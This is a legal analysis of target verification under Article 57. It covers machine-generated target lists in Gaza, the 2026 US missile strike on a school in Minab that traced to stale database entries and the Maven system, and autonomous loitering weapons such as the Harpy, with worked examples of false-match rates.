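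The figure of 3,700 is also not a count of people wrongly killed. The list reportedly had 37,000 names at its peak, and the military may never have attacked many of the people on it. Other analysts or commanders may have removed some of the errors, and some people may have gone through review more than once. The 20-second figure is one source's description of normal practice, not an average from timed records. The calculation also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people the software had marked correctly.

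Even so, the reported review could have contributed little if no one else examined the evidence. When a system is known to be wrong about 10 percent of the names it produces, an officer who can see neither the intelligence nor the system's reasons has almost no way to tell which names are wrong.

### What a substantive review would contain

No treaty specifies what an officer must do before approving a machine-generated target, so the requirements have to come from the duty to verify the target and, in Israel, from the 2006 judgment. To see what they would involve, suppose that software gives a taxi driver a score of 88 because his phone has often been near the phones of known fighters and he belongs to a chat group with two of them.

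An officer who sees only the score cannot judge whether the driver is a fighter. He needs the location records, the messages and the dates. These might show that the driver waits for customers outside a building where fighters live, and that residents use the chat group to arrange repairs to a water pump. The officer should also look for a source the software did not use, and he might record his own view before he sees the score to guard against automation bias.

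The time needed to review a target depends on the evidence. In 20 seconds an officer can notice that a name belongs to a child, but he cannot listen to a one-minute recording. A single minimum review time would be crude, because a clear video of a man firing a rocket needs less study than months of ambiguous phone records. A headquarters could set a typical review time for each type of file and limit daily approvals to the number its officers can review at that pace.

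The officer must also be free to refuse. His refusal has little effect if his superiors judge him by the number of targets he approves, or pass a rejected file around until somebody signs it. A headquarters could keep the first refusal in the file and require a more senior officer to answer it in writing. The refusal rate would also help show whether officers are catching errors. If a system is wrong one time in ten and officers approve every file, they are missing all its errors, unless someone has already removed them.

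Finally, the officer should record why he approved the target. An entry reading "Score 88, male" would not explain why the driver was a lawful target. A useful entry would identify the evidence that the driver fights for an armed group, state how recent and independent that evidence is, and address the innocent explanation for his contacts. The independent investigators required by the 2006 judgment could then compare the entry with what the army learned after the strike.

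Approving the driver as a target does not establish where he is. Software may report that his phone has returned home when his wife is carrying it, so someone must still positively identify him before an attack.

### Whether brief approval can satisfy Article 57

Article 57 sets no minimum time for verifying a target, so it could be argued that brief approval is lawful. Verification is the work of a whole staff, and a commander who approves a prepared list does not repeat every analyst's research. If analysts had already examined each person thoroughly, a final 20-second look might be enough. This argument is consistent with the procedure described by the IDF and with Corn's reasonable-commander test.

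Defenders of brief approval could also cite the reported accuracy of 90 percent, which is well above Norway's more-likely-than-not standard and might satisfy France's "reasonable certainty". The ICRC's 1987 commentary would support the opposite conclusion, since a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong person is surely at least a "slight doubt".

Even when a target is very likely to be correct, an officer who could remove much of the remaining doubt by opening a file has not done everything feasible if he leaves it closed. An average accuracy of 90 percent also describes the list as a whole, so he cannot tell from it whether a particular man was correctly identified.

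The disagreement therefore depends largely on what other work the staff had done and whether a longer review was feasible. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 people would take about 12,300 hours, which a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could complete in 16 days. According to RUSI, Israel's targeting directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Many would have had other urgent work, and some files would have needed much more than 20 minutes. But the military could have started with the people it intended to attack first.

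Most people on the list held low rank, which weakens the case for acting quickly. Under Sari's sliding standard of certainty, killing a junior member at home should usually require more certainty than stopping a rocket crew about to fire. But the anonymous officers described low importance as a reason to spend less time on a target. If their account is accurate and nobody else examined the evidence, it is hard to see how those approvals met Article 57.

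The 2006 judgment is even harder to reconcile with this practice because it requires "most thoroughly verified" information about the person's identity and activity. Israeli government lawyers could reply that the judges were considering a limited number of planned killings, some in places where soldiers could make arrests, rather than a full-scale war against tens of thousands of fighters. That difference may excuse the army from attempting an arrest in many cases, but it is a weaker reason for an officer to approve an attack on a man's home without reading the evidence about him.

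## The strike on the school in Minab in 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had misjudged a building that had stood in the same place for years. That was much easier to check than what a person did for an armed group, which officers had to judge in Gaza and which is hard to establish from a distance.

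### The attack

The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as parts of one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), reports that the walls and entrances were finished no later than 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

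Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, collected accounts from survivors and families. When news of the war reached the school, staff announced that it was closing and began calling parents. Many parents said they had half an hour or less before the strike. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps, and she said the second hit less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that area too. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

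President Trump at first blamed Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American attack. The United States has gone no further in public. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) stated in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reporting contradicts it.

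### Why the death tolls differ

Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, which like the prosecutor based its count on names, has since identified at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

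Most of the larger discrepancies come from how the early total was described. Some outlets reported the 168 people killed as 168 pupils and then added 14 teachers. Iran's president still spoke of 168 murdered children in late November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, which also gives the number of children as 120. Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* explains that UN experts first reported at least 165 dead schoolgirls, while later UN communications referred to 168 people. The school taught boys on one floor and girls on the other, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

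The prosecutor attributed the lower total to detailed investigations. An Iranian parliamentary health spokesman had said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, so the early figure may have counted some victims twice.

### An investigation without a published report

Central Command began its investigation in March. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing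 and that it had no updates.

The Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions on 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, written about ten months into the war, says officials have reportedly deliberately delayed investigations into civilian casualties in Iran. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks and published a one-page summary within about two months.

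Members of Congress have tried to force publication. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026)). A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could delay indefinitely by leaving the investigation open.

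Without the report, nearly all the public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times, Bloomberg and CNN. Other outlets have repeated these findings, sometimes crediting the wrong news organisation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, for instance, credits the Los Angeles Times with discovering an analyst's note that Bloomberg had reported.

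| Reported failure | Original outlet | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data | New York Times | March |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | Bloomberg | June |
| Officials bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence | CNN | July |
| Staff relied too much on Maven, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Bloomberg | September |

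The reports are consistent with one another, but they may share sources. If the same few officials spoke to all three organisations, the reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### How the error survived

The first failure was an outdated database entry, which was a foreseeable problem. Central Command's staff derived the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still classified the school as a military building. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. The Decoder reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

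In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected its database entry. CNN's sources also described a separate surveillance tool that had picked up the changes, which may be the same episode. Repeated reviews that rely on one record can all miss the same error, but here the government also held independent evidence that contradicted the record, and the reviewers apparently never saw that evidence.

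The third failure happened during preparations for the war. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's summary, the sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began.

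Finally, nobody made an effective comparison with recent images. The New York Times reported that when Defense Intelligence Agency data is out of date, officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. It also reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls had been built and the play markings had appeared. Even old imagery might therefore have revealed the school if it was sharp enough and someone had asked what the building was for.

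Two other checks were optional. American doctrine provides for target vetting, a review of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but does not require it. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the opening strikes of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets, though it is unclear whether this included vetting. Review by civilian-harm specialists had become routine but not mandatory, and after Hegseth's cuts no specialist looked at the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed this to the lack of staff and to a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning.

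### Maven in the opening campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, and military staff use it for work ranging from targeting to command and control. Before the war, Central Command's staff entered potential targets into Maven, including the Minab site, whose classification had not been corrected. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. The IRGC's naval division was high on the list of forces that planners wanted to paralyse before Iran could respond.

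In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Maven also contained Claude, a language model developed by the American company Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That total is similar to the number American forces struck, but they may not have been the same targets. Völkerrechtsblog writes that Claude reportedly analysed incoming intelligence and supported the targeting process, and that, according to some reports, the system also generated recommendations. It is also unclear whether Claude had any part in the recommendation to strike the Minab site.

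The most specific criticism came from officials involved in the investigation, who said that some Central Command staff had relied on Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

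After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the new check had already found some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it might not have caught the Minab entry.

### Artificial intelligence, stale data and haste

There is a strong case that old data and haste are enough to explain the strike without AI. The classification was wrong long before Maven processed it, and staff working from paper lists could have copied the error just as easily. People decided to attack more than 1,000 targets in a day. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the internal inquiry reported in March denied that the technology had caused the misidentification, which it called a human error that is common in wartime and sometimes devastating.

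But this explanation does not rule out that AI contributed. In the Völkerrechtsblog analysis, Natali Gbele argues that separating human error from the software may be a mistake, because the software shapes what people see before they decide. A system that rapidly combines many sources can carry one wrong label through much of the process. It may also make the label look better supported than it is, because an officer sees a finished recommendation rather than the single entry behind it, which nobody has updated for years.

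If Maven saved staff members hours of work on target lists, they could have spent that time looking at recent images. The reported pace suggests that the command instead used the time to attack more targets, a choice that the software made possible.

CNN's account complicates the charge of overreliance because, if the target-development platform displayed warnings, the staff had an automated alert. It is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. If the two were separate, some users may have dismissed an alert in one system while trusting the other to catch the same problem.

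On the available evidence, the stale entry and the compressed schedule are enough to explain how a school got onto the list. AI more plausibly helps explain why nobody removed it, because the staff handled more targets, spent less time on each, and some of them assumed that the software was checking. Comparing this list with ones the same staff prepared by hand, to see how often they rechecked old entries, would help test this explanation. The unpublished investigation may contain such evidence.

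### Whether re-verification was feasible

Several facts suggest that a further check was feasible in Minab, in which case Article 57 required it. The building could not move, and the United States chose the day of the attack, whereas the Kabul strike cell believed that a bomb might go off within minutes. Checking satellite images would not have endangered a pilot or warned the enemy. Völkerrechtsblog also cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who observed that journalists had identified the school from open sources alone. He doubted that the military was unable to do the same.

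A defender of the planners could object that the journalists had an advantage because they already knew which building to examine. The planners had more than 1,000 targets and no way of knowing which entry was wrong. They also had too few specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a neglected career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Surprise also had military value, which the law allows planners to take into account.

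The objection is reasonable for files with no sign of trouble, but weaker for a file with a warning. Suppose that a quarter of 1,000 targets relied on old data and that checking each against a recent image took half an hour. Both the share and the time are invented. The checks would take 125 hours, or about one working day for sixteen analysts. Some sites would need longer, but the staff could have started with buildings next to homes, clinics or public roads.

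Planners who ran out of time could have left the building off the first day's list. Surprise mattered mainly to the campaign as a whole, and American forces could still have attacked the rest of the base at Minab that morning while an analyst looked at one doubtful building. It is difficult to see why this was not practicable for a planned attack on a fixed site.

### Competing legal assessments

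In March, Amnesty International concluded that the United States had violated the law of war because it had not taken all feasible precautions. Gbele's analysis supports this conclusion. Gbele also argues that commanders who use decision-support software must assess the software's reliability as well as the target, and that the presence of a human decision-maker is not enough. This is a sensible reading of the duty to evaluate information. But a court would not need it to find a breach in Minab, because the law already required an ordinary check of the old entry if it was feasible.

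In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

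Sassòli and Quintin's view is that an attacker who skips verification has chosen not to distinguish, which helps explain why missiles that struck a particular building might be called "indiscriminate". The Iranian daily Kayhan, in *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, reports that the mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. The mission concluded that the United States had known of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

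An Iranian deputy justice minister went further and called the attack deliberate. The public evidence does not support this, because an uncorrected entry in a target database explains the attack without any intent to hit a school. The White House rejected the mission's findings. Its spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. These remarks do not address whether anyone verified the target.

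The American inquiry reportedly described the strike as a common human error, which suggests the best available defence. If the target file looked complete and the commander never saw a warning, he may have met Corn's reasonable-commander test even though the institution had failed. This defence is stronger for him than for the United States, which has a duty to organise its intelligence so that commanders receive the information it holds. A database that could not be updated with an analyst's correction for seven years is hardly the effective intelligence system that the committee on the Kosovo bombing expected.

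### What an ignored warning changes

The duty to verify applies to every target, with or without a warning, but a warning changes the evidence about whether an attacker fulfilled it. Someone alerted that the intelligence is old knows that it may be unreliable and knows what to do about it. If he proceeds anyway for convenience, he cannot easily claim that he had no reason to look again. The state has then probably breached the duty, if the check was feasible.

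The answer could be different if an officer dismissed the alert after examining a recent image elsewhere, because he would have done what the alert was meant to prompt. It would also matter if he had tried and failed to obtain an image, although he would still have to decide whether the remaining evidence was good enough. CNN's sources used the word "expediency", which describes neither case. A recorded reason would let an investigator distinguish these cases.

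Individual criminal responsibility depends more on the content of the warning and who saw it. A note that children attend school in the building would make a decision to attack look at least reckless. An automatic message that an entry is more than five years old gives users much less information. If hundreds of entries carry the same message and almost all of those entries are still correct, users will learn to dismiss it. They may know that some targets on the list are probably wrong without knowing of any particular danger to this school.

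The UN mission evidently thought that the United States knew enough to be reckless. CNN's account supports that view if senior officials understood the warnings and decided to override them as a group. The support is weaker if junior staff clicked through routine messages. The Pentagon's records could settle this question, since they should show the text of each alert, who dismissed it, and when.

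### An independent check and a mandatory stop

An independent check would have needed evidence other than the database entry. An analyst could have described the building from its coordinates and a recent image, without seeing the label "military". A wall, a separate entrance, a football pitch and play markings would have given the analyst good reason to suspect a school. Asking whether the site was "still" an IRGC facility would have encouraged the analyst to look for signs of the base next door.

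Some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison of targets with public services such as Google Maps, with any discrepancies sent to a person for review. This would be cheap, and it might have worked for the school in Minab, which operated openly. It would work less well for a new clinic that is missing from the map, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school. The comparison should therefore prompt a closer look, not decide the target's status.

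The civilian-harm specialists might have done a similar check, but it is uncertain whether they would have questioned this site. Even at half an hour per target, the one specialist left at Central Command would have needed 500 hours to review 1,000 targets.

Unlike an alert, a mandatory stop would keep the software from passing the target on to the commander until someone had attached an image taken after a set date and recorded what it showed. If nobody did so in time, the target would drop off the list. A busy user's inaction would then have removed the school from the list, whereas in the system that CNN's sources described, doing nothing about the warning left it there.

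Such a stop would be only as effective as the check it required. The age of the imagery in the Minab file suggests that an officer could have attached a newer picture, glanced at the roof and released the target. Commanders under pressure would also ask for a way to override the block, and would sometimes need one for targets that threaten immediate harm. For a planned strike on a fixed building, the override could require a named senior officer to write down why the check was impossible and why the attack could not wait. If headquarters counted these overrides, a sudden rise before an operation would show that staff could not complete the checks on schedule.

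Striking at a different time might have saved the pupils even if every check had failed. The missiles arrived late on a Saturday morning, an ordinary school day in Iran, and the same strike at night would probably have destroyed an empty school. Planners who believed the building was military had no particular reason to wait for its occupants to leave, and a later attack might have lost the advantage of surprise. They would have had a reason to wait if they had treated the unresolved warning as a sign that civilians might be inside.

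## Weapons that find their own targets

The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a place that people had picked from a database. Missiles that navigate to coordinates set before launch do not select targets. Operators launch other weapons without a particular target. They tell the weapon what sort of object to look for and where, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. The last human decision therefore comes before anyone knows which object the weapon will strike.

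Sari places these weapons between a missile that attacks a target people have already chosen and a weapon that would carry out the whole targeting cycle alone, from first detection to legal validation. Sari considers the latter unrealistic for now, because even headquarters, with far more computing power and data, have automated only separate tasks. The usual candidate for a weapon that finds its own targets is the Turkish Kargu-2, an armed drone reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel credited it with the ability to "fire, forget and find", but the panel's account does not establish that the drone developed or validated targets on board.

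### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, operators give it a search area and a library of signals from known hostile systems. The Harpy flies to the area and circles over it, comparing each radar emission it detects with the library. If a signal matches, the weapon dives onto the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

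The Harpy's operator does not need to know where any radar is. By contrast, when an aircrew fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar it has already found, the missile uses its sensor only to hit that radar more accurately. Sari also distinguishes the Harpy from mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, because a mine waits for something to set it off while the Harpy searches and compares.

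The SPICE-250 is a guided munition from another Israeli company, Rafael. It carries a camera and software trained to recognize certain types of target. As Rafael describes it, the pilot selects a target type during the flight and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Near the end of its flight, the weapon compares the camera's images with what the software learned in training and homes in on its assigned target. Rafael has said that if the weapon cannot find that target, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else. The company mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

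Sari's second model goes well beyond this documented use. He imagines an operator sending a weapon with similar image recognition to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations are unknown. The weapon classifies each object it detects, ranks those that qualify and divides its attacks among them. It then tracks each chosen object and confirms the match before striking.

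### How operator and weapon share the verification

Both weapons take over part of target verification. The table applies Sari's four elements to them.

| Element of target verification | Harpy | Hypothetical search with image recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator supplies the signal library and search area; weapon detects emissions | Operator supplies the target profiles and search area; weapon detects objects |
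| Assessing its reliability | Operator sets the required confidence; weapon compares the signal with the library | Operator sets the required confidence; weapon compares the object with learned features |
| Legal characterization | Operator, before launch | Operator, before launch, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
| Confirming the individual target | Weapon, immediately before it attacks | Weapon, which must also track the object until impact |

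The Harpy's share of the targeting judgement is narrower mainly because of what it senses. Its operator has decided that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and the weapon searches for the emission that defines such a radar, so little judgement remains about what the object is. The second weapon searches for visual features that usually go with a military vehicle, such as a long tube on a heavy chassis. A lorry carrying pipes may have the same features, so the reliability of the match depends on how closely the learned features correspond to the legal category of military objectives.

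The Harpy also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, whereas the second weapon has to keep tracking the same object while it ranks targets and approaches. If two similar vehicles pass each other under a bridge, the weapon may end up tracking the wrong one.

If the second weapon could learn after launch, adjusting its profiles or its required confidence, it would change the operator's legal characterization as well as apply it. The ICRC considers a weapon that changes in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot foresee what it will attack.

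The Harpy can still be unsafe in some places even though it does only a small part of the verification. A matching signal may come from a decoy. Even when the signal is genuine, the weapon cannot use it to tell who lives next to the radar, so it could verify its target correctly and still cause excessive civilian harm.

### When the legal assessment must be complete

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that people can do so only before activating the weapon, since nobody intervenes afterward. It therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment the user must be sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC compares this to a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the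 moment soldiers lay a mine.

Sari replies that an operator cannot verify an individual radar that nobody has found yet. If people had to do all of the verification themselves, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Sari notes that the ICRC does not go that far, since it proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons. He concludes that the ICRC should give up the claim that a machine may never make a legal assessment.

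One possible defence of the ICRC's position is that an operator may know enough about every potential target without knowing which one the weapon will select. If enemy warships are the only vessels in a closed stretch of sea, any vessel that matches the profile will be a lawful target. Sari would point out that the weapon must still recognise a warship, but here the choice between the two theories hardly affects the decision to launch.

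It matters much more in a district where launchers and lorries share the roads. The ICRC would forbid the launch unless the user could rule out unlawful strikes in advance. Sari would allow the weapon to carry out all four elements of verification if it could do so to the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely harm to civilians. But where people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, he argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal.

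Sari has the better reading of the duty to verify, because the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to types of object. But the ICRC is right to put so much weight on the decision to launch, because once the weapon is searching without supervision, nobody can correct a badly chosen area or a profile that fits too many civilian vehicles.

### Proportionality and cancellation

Planners also cannot weigh the expected civilian harm until they know which radar the weapon will attack, because the same type of radar might stand on an empty hill or beside a block of flats. The military advantage varies too, since destroying a radar that covers tomorrow's flight path is more useful than destroying one the enemy is about to abandon. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected its target. Until then, planners also cannot finish minimizing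 civilian harm or choose the target that endangers civilians least from several equally useful ones.

Sari insists that planners remain bound by these duties and sees three ways for them to comply. First, the weapon could send its information to a person, who would assess the strike. This would slow the attack and require a working communications link. Second, software could make the assessment, but he finds near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make the value judgements involved. Third, the weapon could withdraw whenever it detected a risk to civilians. This would require less capable software but would rule out many attacks. It would also be hard to avoid every risk to civilian property, even in places where the weapon could avoid people.

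Withdrawal also depends on suitable sensors. A weapon that senses only radar signals could not detect a family beside the antenna, so its operator would have to establish before launch that people were unlikely to be there.

The ICRC requires users to ensure in advance that every possible strike will be proportionate. If several strikes are part of one operation, such as an attack by loitering weapons on the radars of an air-defence system, the ICRC allows users to judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Users must assess the advantage of unconnected strikes separately.

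The duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies once the problem "becomes apparent", but an operator with no link to the weapon cannot learn what it senses. The Harpy's automatic abort helps only partly, because it responds to the loss of a signal and would not respond to a school near the target.

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons designed so that users can monitor them, intervene and deactivate them in time. A weapon that does not allow this should destroy or neutralize itself and have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. A weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker's failure to take a precaution. If another available weapon would let a person stop the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

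### Whether a person must make the judgement

Legal scholars had argued about human judgement in these weapons for years before Sari wrote. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) opposed Human Rights Watch's call to ban fully autonomous weapons. They accepted that some conceivable designs would be unlawful in themselves, but held that others would be unlawful only if commanders misused them. In their view, humans are always involved to some extent, because someone must program the weapon and someone must decide to use it in a particular place. They also warned that a ban might rule out weapons that could harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

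Schmitt and Thurnher expected military pressure to remove people from individual decisions. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and combat may become too fast for people to follow. Jamming makes human supervision a weaker safeguard, since the link may fail just when someone needs to stop an attack. But a weapon that operates without a link may still be unable to verify its targets. Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. That argument is weaker now that the ICRC counts certain loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use.

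In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a person to perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He also notes that states disagree about whether the law requires human involvement. He quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human decision-makers as a product of history that could change.

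Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached the opposite conclusion in a 2016 essay on what they call the obligation to exercise discretion in warfare. As Sari summarises their case, the law requires an attacker to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot do so, so autonomous weapons are unlawful. On this view, a commander who defines a type of target in advance has not exercised discretion over a particular vehicle that the weapon later finds.

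Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. Sari answers that naming who bears a duty does not settle what tools they may use to fulfil it, and that the equally authentic French text is not confined to natural persons. Other lawyers point to the rule that an attacker must treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, since doubt seems to be a human state of mind. Sari thinks a weapon can implement this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

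That answer works when the weapon's measurements reflect the doubt. It fails if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong match, for example because nobody trained it on lorries carrying pipes. A person who knew of a nearby building site might doubt the match for a reason the software could not take into account.

If better software let a machine make fewer mistakes than trained people under the same conditions, Jensen would have a strong case for letting it apply the rules. That accuracy would not answer Lieblich and Benvenisti if discretion means more than reaching the correct result. But Article 57 requires specific steps to protect civilians and never mentions discretion as a separate duty, so the text better supports Sari and Jensen. Even under their reading, an attacker must still show that a particular weapon can perform those steps in a particular place.

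### A search for ten launchers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the place. A commander wants to send loitering weapons into a district that contains 10 rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. The software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for launchers. If the weapons examine every vehicle once, the expected results are:

correct matches = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

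false matches = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The software classifies about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but only 49 percent of its matches are launchers (9.5 ÷ 19.5) because other vehicles vastly outnumber launchers, just as friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles around the Patriot batteries in 2003. A match in this district would not meet even Norway's standard that a target be more likely lawful than not.

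The weapons would be attacking the ten lorries themselves, so the commander cannot treat the lorries as collateral damage and ask whether their loss is excessive. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, as a commander who knew these figures would.

Limits on the mission can change the result. Each row below changes only the condition named, except the last, which combines two.

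| Limit on the search (invented numbers) | Launchers struck | Lorries struck | Share of strikes that hit launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Half the district, with the same mix of vehicles | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| A forest with 8 launchers and 100 lorries | 7.6 | 1 | 88% |
| One hour instead of ten | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| Stricter matching | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| No more than two strikes | about 1 | about 1 | 49% |
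| The forest, with stricter matching | 6.4 | 0.1 | 98% |

If the vehicles are evenly mixed across a district, halving the search area halves the number of mistakes, but each strike is as likely to be wrong as before. Limiting the search to the forest makes each strike more likely to be correct, because it excludes 900 lorries and only two launchers. The commander needs intelligence about where the enemy hides and where civilians drive to choose such an area, so the quality of the weapon's verification depends partly on staff work before launch.

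The one-hour search assumes that the launchers stay put, that 100 different lorries pass through the district each hour, and that the weapons can cover the whole district in that time. A longer search brings more civilian traffic past the sensors. It may also give the software repeated chances to make a mistake. If the 1,000 lorries stayed in the district and the weapons examined each of them ten times, about 96 would trigger at least one match, provided that the errors were independent:

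1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 96

Real errors would be less independent, because a lorry that resembles a launcher will probably resemble one each time. Jensen quotes an article stating that the Harpy NG, an advanced version of the Harpy, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. In that time, people fleeing the fighting may fill a district that was empty at launch.

With stricter matching, the operator demands more confidence before a strike. In the table, the software then recognises only 80 percent of launchers but mistakes just one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. The commander misses one or two more launchers but spares nine lorries.

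The type of target matters just as much. If the commander added ten self-propelled guns to the mission, the software recognised them at the original rate, and it mistook another 1 percent of lorries for guns, the weapons would average 19 correct matches and 20 false ones. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, partly because they are easier to tell from civilian objects. It warns that a weapon meant to hit utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A civilian truck borrowed by soldiers also becomes civilian again when they return it, but it looks the same.

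The restriction is sensible, but it would not have prevented the ten false matches, because rocket launchers are military by nature. A commander must also ask what else in the area looks like the target. People pose a harder problem because their status can change in seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands, which may look to a sensor much like preparing to shoot. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

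A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm from an error that nobody foresaw, though it does not make any one strike more accurate. It protects civilians only if someone examines the results before allowing more strikes. An officer could do this after two strikes, much as commanders halted the Patriot batteries once they had recognised the danger.

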